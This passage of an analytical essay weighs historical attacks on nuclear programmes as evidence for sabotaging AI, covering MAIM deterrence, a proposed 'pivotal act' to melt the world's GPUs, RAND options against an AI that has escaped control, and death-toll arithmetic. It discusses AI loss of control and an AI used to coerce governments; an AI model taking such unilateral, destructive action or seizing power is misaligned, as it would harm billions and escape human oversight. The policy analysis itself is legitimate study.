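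*Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work* (Glaser, 2017) reports that Iran responded to the Stuxnet attack on its centrifuges with several waves of cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Stuxnet also spread to more than 100,000 computers around the world, although its makers had designed it not to spread beyond the centrifuges.

On 11 April 2021 another act of sabotage damaged Natanz, and Tehran blamed Israel, according to RFE/RL (2021). Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent and called this a response to the sabotage, according to SIPRI's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* (2021). Most power reactors need less than 5 percent, and nuclear weapons usually use about 90 percent. An Iranian diplomat also promised that Iran would replace the damaged centrifuges and add 1,000 others that were more powerful, according to Crisis Group.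 Davenport, Masterson and Kim suggest that the saboteurs may also have wanted to derail talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear deal.

Israel began openly bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about thirty people, but gave warning before firing at an American base in Qatar. The Israeli and American bombing destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

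The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first attacks of the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran struck neighbouring states, including the Amazon data centres there, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. At least 9,000 people have died across the region. Iran was defending its government as well as its nuclear programme, so the scale of its response is a poor guide to how a state would react to an attack on one technology.

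In October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the nuclear sites damaged in 2025 and 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). That is a setback for Iran, but inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025. Grossi also wants access because Iran has a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). In November, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

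### Attacks on Russia's nuclear forces

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged at least one of the radars that Russia uses to watch for nuclear missiles. Ukraine made no formal announcement, and American officials privately told Ukraine they were worried. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers, and President Zelenskyy celebrated publicly. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

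Five days later Russia fired more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine and described the barrage as retaliation for Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia had launched similar numbers of drones before, so it is hard to tell how much of this attack would have happened anyway.

Both Ukrainian attacks hit existing weapons and sensors, so they are better evidence of how a nuclear-armed state reacts to losing some of its forces than of how it would react to losing a research programme. Russia could also keep hurting Ukraine without using nuclear weapons.

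### Do attacks slow a programme down?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the Osirak raid delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons by as much as 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, drawing on technical estimates and the accounts of four Iraqi nuclear scientists. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and US congressional researchers thought it would probably have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough for one. French technicians were also there every day and would probably have noticed any cheating.

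Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses newer Iraqi sources and finds that the Osirak raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that, after the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear centre.

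Reiter's history complicates the claim that the raid created the programme, because it reports that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Both accounts can be true if that order achieved little, and Braut-Hegghammer's study, as quoted by USC Dornsife, describes Iraq's efforts before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". There is therefore good evidence that Iraq tried harder afterwards. It is less clear that Iraq would have stayed disorganised without the raid, since Saddam was also at war with Iran and had other reasons to want a bomb.

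*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime attacks delayed programmes modestly, and that wartime attacks did less because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. But *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) notes that only two of the attacks took place in peacetime, and two cases are too few to establish a general rule. The effect of the attack on Osirak is disputed, and a civil war made rebuilding very unlikely soon after the raid on Syria.

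Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that already has the knowledge and trained staff can recover faster, and an attack may convince its leaders that they need a bomb to prevent another. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis. It fits Syria and Iran's decision to enrich further in 2021, but Iran's failure to repair its sites by October 2026 fits less well. Repeated bombing may have stopped Iran from rebuilding, even if a single attack would have spurred it on.

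### The dispute over Stuxnet

Estimates of the delay that Stuxnet caused to Iran's nuclear programme range from none to more than five years. The software destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges, and estimates of the share of Natanz's centrifuges this represented range from a ninth to a fifth. The security company Kaspersky Lab said Stuxnet might have set Iran back by five years or more.

Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues from IAEA records that the Stuxnet attack did not significantly set back Iran's enrichment programme. Performance at Natanz improved every year, including during the attack. Glaser cites a rise in production from 80 to 120 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month. Barzashka thinks the attack may have helped Iran, because its engineers learned to protect their equipment while foreign governments relaxed.

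Production might have risen faster without the attack, so its rise does not settle whether Stuxnet set back Iran's programme. Barzashka concedes this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, examined the centrifuges instead and found the overall effect hard to assess. The institute later concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of the uranium stockpile, according to the newspaper Dawn.

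Both sets of evidence are consistent with a delay of some months, but not with one of five years, because Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013.

### What separates restraint from retaliation?

Iraq's restraint in 1981 is weak evidence of what Saddam wanted to do, because he had no good way to hit Israel. Iran in 2025 had hundreds of missiles that could reach Israel, and used them. But Syria also had missiles in 2007 and did not retaliate, so a victim's ability to strike back can't fully explain whether it does.

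Public humiliation may help explain the difference in responses. Assad could pretend that little had happened, and so could Iran for a while with Stuxnet, since managers at Natanz first blamed human error. People around the world watched the bombing in June 2025, and the Iranian government would have looked helpless if it had done nothing.

Death tolls differed just as sharply. Stuxnet killed nobody, the Osirak raid killed 11 people, and the bombing of June 2025 killed about a thousand. A large bombing campaign is deadly and impossible to hide, so we can't tell from these cases whether deaths or humiliation had more effect on how states responded.

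Victims could also respond without going to war. Iran could hack banks after Stuxnet and enrich more uranium after the sabotage of 2021. Such responses let leaders look strong at home and gave them something to bargain with.

The record probably makes retaliation look less likely than it is, because attackers probably avoided states that were likely to retaliate. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but neither attack took place. Direct attacks on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear sites have been rare. Apart from Ukraine's attacks on Russia, one of the few was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at an Israeli reactor. The missiles missed, and Israel stayed out of the war at America's request.

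Fear of retaliation does not always prevent an attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) studied every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. It found that states accepted serious consequences when they thought the other country's bomb would threaten their security. This finding is central to the idea that states would sabotage one another's AI.

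### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rival states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance in order to deter them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

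*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not it could control the AI. If the state lost control, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it could develop weapons that left its rivals defenceless. The rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to start.

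The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. These start with spying and covert sabotage, followed by open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres or their power plants. The most severe are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. To limit the harm, they recommend agreeing on the ladder in advance, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots.

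*Superintelligence Strategy* also says that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The evidence for this is weak. The attacks on data centres in 2026 took place in wars that had other causes, and no government has said it attacked a data centre to prevent superintelligence. Covert sabotage might have gone unnoticed, but a threat can only deter states that know about it.

The nuclear record also gives some reason for doubt. The United States considered attacking the Chinese and North Korean programmes, India considered attacking Pakistan's, and the Soviet Union proposed a joint attack on South Africa's. None of these attacks took place, and all four targets later built nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that superintelligence would be a much greater threat than a first bomb, but this would change what governments do only if they believed it in time.

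### Objections to MAIM

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja responded to several objections to MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. One is that states can't see enough of one another's AI research. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold warned that a sudden advance might catch rivals off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race to build superintelligence, which would create them even without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections.

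Iran's behaviour since its nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025 is evidence against that expectation. Iran shut inspectors out of the damaged sites, and outsiders now know less about its uranium than they did before. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. A threat might still work better than an attack, since a state that has not yet been hit has more to lose by refusing inspections.

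Critics also say that MAIM lacks red lines, clear limits that would trigger sabotage if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at the point where AI carries out all the research needed to design its successor. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put it at months or years, and that inspections would allow earlier limits. They add that vague threats can deter too, since no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Governments could also disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line if companies hand research over to AI gradually.

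Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A state that gives up its AI project loses the project, and so does a state that is sabotaged, so the threat may add little. Suppose success is worth *V* compared with stopping, sabotage costs *C* more than stopping, and the chance of sabotage is *p*. Continuing is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*V* > *pC*

If *C* is close to zero, a state should continue even when it is almost certain to fail. If *p* is 90 percent, *C* has to be at least a ninth of *V* to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that MAIM raises *C*, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and face more severe steps on the ladder. They also argue that slowing a determined rival is useful even if nothing deters it. But *C* can become large enough to matter only if states are willing to move towards the top of the ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

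Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence depends on reliable retaliation and on knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because states would sabotage a project before it succeeded instead of punishing an attack afterwards. This is a fair reply about deterring the project, but it does not address how the victim would respond to sabotage. A victim that misidentifies the saboteur could retaliate against an innocent state.

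The RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against whatever rivals build, rather than race for advanced AI or try to restrict it. This advice conflicts with MAIM, which relies on data centres staying vulnerable and treats efforts to harden them as provocative.

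### Why a strike on every state would be different

In each of these cases, one or two attackers hit a single country, so other governments could mediate, supply aid or urge restraint, as the United States did with Israel in 1991. If someone destroyed every AI chip on Earth, all the major powers would be victims at once, and none would be a neutral mediator.

The attacker would also need every nuclear-armed state to hold back. If each of the nine had a 5 percent chance of retaliating and decided independently, the chance of at least one retaliating would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent. The 5 percent is invented, and the decisions would not be independent, since one country's alert could alarm the others.

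A worldwide strike would give victims some reasons for restraint that Iran did not have. No government would suffer the humiliation alone, and if the strike disabled only AI chips, there might be few deaths in the first days. But the victims would lose about $600 billion of equipment, worth far more than a reactor or a thousand centrifuges, and no government could hide the loss from the public as Syria hid the loss of its reactor.

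When their programmes were attacked, Iraq and Iran responded mainly by putting more effort into them, which let their leaders defy the attacker without starting a war. Yudkowsky's machines would remove this option by preventing any rebuilding, so a government that wanted to defy the attacker would have more reason to use force.

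## Do the costs defeat the purpose of the act?

People who imagine destroying the world's AI chips want to save lives, so the act would defeat its purpose if its side effects undid or outweighed that benefit. This could happen in three ways. Failed services and war could kill more people than the act could be expected to save. A war or an arms race could drive governments back to building dangerous AI, perhaps with less caution. Or a government could seize the AI that had done the damage and use it for its own ends.

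Disabling only AI chips could save lives on balance even if the danger from AI were fairly small, provided nuclear-armed states did not retaliate. If the act disabled computing in general, that danger would have to be large for the act to save more lives than it cost.

### Conflict before anyone acts

Andrew Critch thinks a plan to disable the world's computing would cause trouble long before anyone carried it out. In *"Pivotal act" intentions* he imagines an AI company that plans to shut down all its competitors by force. It would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) describes how others would react. Rival companies would fear that this one might destroy the world by mistake, and would hurry to build an advanced AI first so that they could carry out their own version of the plan. The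 company's chief executive would also have reason to worry, because an employee willing to destroy other people's property for the greater good might steal the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

Critch also denies that a company would have to act alone. The company would probably develop other surprising AI abilities before it had an AI able to melt GPUs, and it could show these to influential outsiders, who might then help bring in regulation. He prefers a "pivotal process", in which many companies and states each make part of the change. Some might make the internet more secure, while others might install equipment, country by country, to shut down hardware running a rogue AI.

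Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are. Another critic complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting every major government to agree. The critic thought acting alone was far more likely to succeed, even allowing for how rivals would react. Governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, although its danger is easier to understand than AI's and there is much less money in it.

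The writer Scott Alexander suggested, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning group that found itself with an AI able to stop all the others should use it. If every well-meaning group expected this of the rest, they would have no need to race one another. But each group would have to recognise the others as well-meaning, and most groups trust themselves more than their rivals.

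Critch wrote that no successful AI company had such a plan, so nobody has seen how rivals would respond to one. Companies have raced without one, which suggests that a plan would speed up the race but not create it. His fears seem better founded for the period after the act. Iraq and Iran put more effort into their nuclear programmes after those programmes were attacked, and governments that had just watched an AI do what no army could would badly want their own. If the destruction stopped, factories could replace the chips within a year or two. If it continued, governments would look for hardware that the machines did not recognise.

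### Who would end up with the AI?

In an online discussion, a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether a major government would back the team that melted the GPUs. If not, the commenter expected the nearest authority to arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate the AI and force the team to use it for other goals.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to find and melt every GPU without hurting anyone could probably melt other things too, or "demonstrate the credibly threatening ability to do so", and that police and soldiers would then leave the team alone. He admitted he did not see how a team could get into that position in anything like the present world. He expected none of the owners of the big AI companies, or their governments, to knowingly go along with a pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine the head of an AI company making an emergency pact with Singapore. The commenter doubted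 this would help, because larger governments would want the AI and Singapore would face enormous pressure after helping to destroy so much of other people's property. Yudkowsky replied that having such an ally would make Singapore less attractive to threaten.

His answer deals with the risk of arrest by making the team a military power, which makes nuclear war more likely. A nuclear-armed state facing a group that might be able to melt its missiles could decide to attack before it lost them. The team would also need an AI that could defend it against every army on Earth. In a different discussion, a critic argued that the team would in effect have to become a world government, and that building an AI that could manage this safely might be almost as hard as completely solving the alignment problem.

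Deterring governments would not settle who gave the AI its orders, either. Members of the team could fall out, or an ally could demand a say. Another commenter expected a power struggle over any AI that obeyed orders and was strong enough to stop all the others, and thought the most ruthless people would probably win. That prediction may be too gloomy, but nobody has described a way to prevent such a struggle.

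### Would such a careful AI need to melt anything?

An AI would have to understand a great deal about the world to melt a data centre's chips while sparing the GPU in a hospital scanner. If people could trust it to do that everywhere, they could probably also trust it with something less destructive, such as finding secret data centres for inspectors or helping researchers with alignment. Without that trust, they could not count on it to spare the hospital scanner.

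A defender of the act could reply that gentler measures depend on other people's cooperation. Inspectors may locate a secret data centre but be unable to close it, and a careless company may ignore a method that researchers find for making AI safe. Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that no weak act would be enough rests on this kind of reasoning. But a forceful act need not be so destructive. Altering GPUs so that nobody could train AI on them, as he reportedly suggested later, would stop the same companies without destroying any phones.

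The objection is therefore a good reason not to melt the GPUs, but it isn't a reason to reject every pivotal act. Yudkowsky accepts this, since he has said he knows of an easier one.

### When RAND thinks disabling electronics could be worth it

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do by itself, at short notice, about an AI that had already escaped human control and spread around the world. The RAND paper considers only cases in which the AI poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. One option is to disable electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions. Vermeer thinks this could make sense only if four things were true:

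- **It would work.** The pulses would have to disable enough of the equipment the AI relied on, and nobody could know whether they would without trying.
- **The means exist.** The United States would need enough suitable weapons to do this worldwide.
- **The AI would suffer more than people would.** An AI with backups or protected robots might recover, while people would have wrecked the computers, telephones and power grids they needed to fight it.
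- **Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.** Unless the United States had convinced them of its intentions, the operation would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike".

Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide operation. If people knew which machines the AI was using, cutting the power to the data centres that house them would probably be better.

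Shutting down the internet would avoid the nuclear explosions, but the US government would have to gain control of organisations in many countries at once, and the shutdown would work only if the AI couldn't find another way to communicate. Even then it would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove the AI from every infected machine, without the internet to help them organise. Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools that hunted down the rogue AI might work better, though they are speculative. A tightly controlled tool might lose to an opponent with no such limits, but if people gave the tool more freedom, they might lose control of it too.

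Melting chips would not require a nuclear explosion, so retaliation would be less likely than in Vermeer's scenario. But the case for melting them is weaker in another respect, because someone who destroyed the chips in advance would be acting on a forecast, whereas Vermeer's president would be responding to an AI that was already attacking or about to.

Acting late may also defeat the purpose, because control may already be impossible to regain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which people could regain control, but with extreme losses, from those in which they could not regain it at all. In the second kind, destroying the world's computing would kill people and save nobody. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. Vermeer likewise concludes that governments should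 plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one.

### A break-even calculation

The world has about 8.2 billion people. Let *D* be the number who would die because services failed, and *q* the chance that the act would start a nuclear war killing *W* people. The act would then kill *D* + *qW* people on average. It saves lives on balance only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than

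(*D* + *qW*) / 8.2 billion

The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* reports the usual figure for *W*, an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. The attacks themselves would kill about 360 million. Most of the others would starve within two years, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The estimate assumes that countries stop trading food and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops.

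The estimate of 5 billion deaths may be too high. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, finds it more likely that countries would use about half of their weapons than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, while the 5 billion estimate assumes 4,400. The review's committee did no modelling of its own, so it offers no alternative death toll. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the famine, and is especially large for the fires and human behaviour. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. On the other hand, Xia and colleagues used the population of 2010, and the same share of today's population would be about 6.5 billion.

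For *D*, earlier estimates give a rough figure in each case:

- **AI-chip loss:** 90,000 deaths, if the sudden drop in demand blacked out the whole world for a day and people died at the rate they did in New York in 2003. If the grid held, there might be very few.
- **All-GPU loss:** 3 million, the toll of a month-long worldwide blackout at the same daily rate. This is pessimistic if the power stays on, though it leaves out deaths from lost phones and scanners.
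- **General computing loss:** 440 million, the number of people who would go without food in one of the estimates by Cole and colleagues, or the billion in the Science Focus story.

The chances of war in this table are invented. Each figure is the smallest cut in the chance of extinction, in percentage points, that would make up for the deaths.

| Case | Deaths from failed services | No nuclear war | 1% chance of war | 10% chance of war |
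|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-chip loss | 90,000 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| All-GPU loss | 3 million | 0.04 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| General computing loss | 440 million | 5.4 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| General computing loss | 1 billion | 12.2 | 12.8 | 18.3 |

For an AI-chip loss, the result depends almost entirely on the risk of war. Failed services would matter more than war only if the chance of war were below about 1 in 55,000. The required cut also depends heavily on *W*, the number of people the war would kill. At a 10 percent chance of war, it falls from 6.1 percentage points to 2.4 if *W* is 2 billion, and to 0.4 if *W* is 360 million.

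Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone cannot justify a general computing loss with a 10 percent chance of war, because the expected harm would exceed the benefit of removing the AI danger entirely. An AI-chip loss with a 1 percent chance of war would easily be justified if it ended the danger permanently. If it merely delayed the danger by a year or two, it would be justified only if people used that time to reduce the danger from 10 percent to below 9.4 percent. Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone by default, could accept the harm in any row of the table if the act worked.

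The formula is slightly too strict because it counts people killed by the act who would have died anyway if AI later killed everyone. After a general computing loss, it may also count the same famine deaths twice. More importantly, it omits the possibility that the act would increase the danger from AI. If Critch is right about the arms race, the "cut" could be negative, and no death toll would be low enough to satisfy the formula.

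### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent future births, about 130 billion of them if humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at roughly today's rate of 130 million a year. If those lives count as well as the 8.2 billion people alive now, a general computing loss that killed 440 million people and had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war would need to cut the chance of extinction by only about 0.7 percentage points, instead of 11.5.

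This assumes that humanity would recover from the war. *Extinction of the human species* describes direct extinction from a nuclear war as unlikely, which leaves some chance of it. If that chance were 1 in 100, a 10 percent chance of war would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The act would have to reduce the risk of extinction from AI by more than that, no matter how many future people one counted.

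Counting future people also makes other mistakes worse. If a government seized the AI and used it to keep itself in power indefinitely, many generations could live under its rule. If the machines prevented AI chips permanently, those generations would also lose the benefits a safe AI could have brought. A two-year delay would do little for them unless it changed what people eventually built.

### If killing bystanders is wrong

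Many people would reject this arithmetic because it treats a patient's death when a hospital's scanner stops as acceptable. If it is always wrong to knowingly cause an innocent person's death, then all three cases are wrong, since even the loss of AI chips would probably kill someone.

Few people hold such a strict rule, because building a motorway also predictably leads to deaths. A more common view, the doctrine of double effect, is that it is sometimes permissible to cause a death as a foreseen side effect when causing it on purpose would be wrong, provided that the benefit is great enough and no less harmful method would work. *Contrastive Intentions*, a philosophy article, discusses a man who knowingly causes a family's death. Philosophers widely accept that people in such cases do not intend the bad results they foresee. Someone who melted AI chips would not intend the patient's death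 either, since the plan would work just as well if the patient lived.

The doctrine might therefore permit disabling AI chips, but only if nothing less harmful could stop dangerous AI. This condition is hard to meet if an agreed halt is possible, or if the same AI could do something less harmful. Disabling computing in general would be even harder to defend, because it could kill hundreds of millions of people.

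In a 2016 thesis, Markoc rejects the doctrine of double effect, holding that people's intentions may show what kind of people they are but never make an act right or wrong. If that is right, the attacker could not excuse the patient's death by saying that nobody wanted it. Whether the act is wrong would still depend on whether saving a much larger number of people could justify it.

Drivers accept some risk in return for the use of roads, and voters can change the rules, but nobody would have asked for the consent of the patient or of the billions of people whom a nuclear war might kill. A defender of the act can answer that AI companies have not asked for their consent either. That is a fair complaint against the companies, but it does not give a third party permission to add another risk.

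### An agreed and enforced halt

Yudkowsky argues for stopping AI by law. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would be evil and useless. He writes that stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay all the deaths he expects from AI, not prevent 5 percent of them. He adds that violent movements tend to lose public sympathy.

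His argument is about attacks on one person or company. Destroying every chip at once would not fail for the same reason, since nobody would have the hardware to carry on. But his point that people can predict and avoid lawful force does apply. A government that had signed a treaty would know which data centres were illegal and what would happen if it built one. It would have far less reason to mistake enforcement for the start of a war than a government whose chips had suddenly been destroyed.

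Enforcement would still carry a real risk of retaliation. Yudkowsky would have the treaty's members bomb an illegal data centre in North Korea if diplomacy failed, even though the country has around 50 nuclear weapons. He doubts that it would retaliate with them. North Korea would have had a warning, would know who was attacking and could see that the target was a single building.

Suppose that either a strike on all AI chips or an agreed halt would cut the chance of extinction by 5 points. If the strike carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, it would be worth about 4.4 points after subtracting the expected deaths. A halt with a 0.1 percent chance of war and no deaths from failed services would be worth about 4.9. The strike would then be better only if the halt were less than about nine-tenths as likely to happen as the strike. With a 10 percent chance of war, the strike would be expected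 to kill more people than it saved, so even a small chance of a halt would be better.

The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether governments would agree to a halt. Yudkowsky notes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building nuclear weapons, yet governments greatly slowed their spread without one. Commenters on his essay replied that governments agreed to this only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and that AI is worth far more commercially than nuclear weapons ever were. Both points suggest a halt would be harder to achieve, perhaps much harder. But nobody has built machines that could melt the world's chips, or an AI that could be trusted to direct them, so the strike is not obviously easier to achieve.

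A group could not easily pursue a treaty while secretly preparing to destroy all the world's chips. A treaty would require governments to let inspectors into their data centres and to believe that other countries were not cheating. Governments that discovered the plan would have good reason to hide some of their chips.
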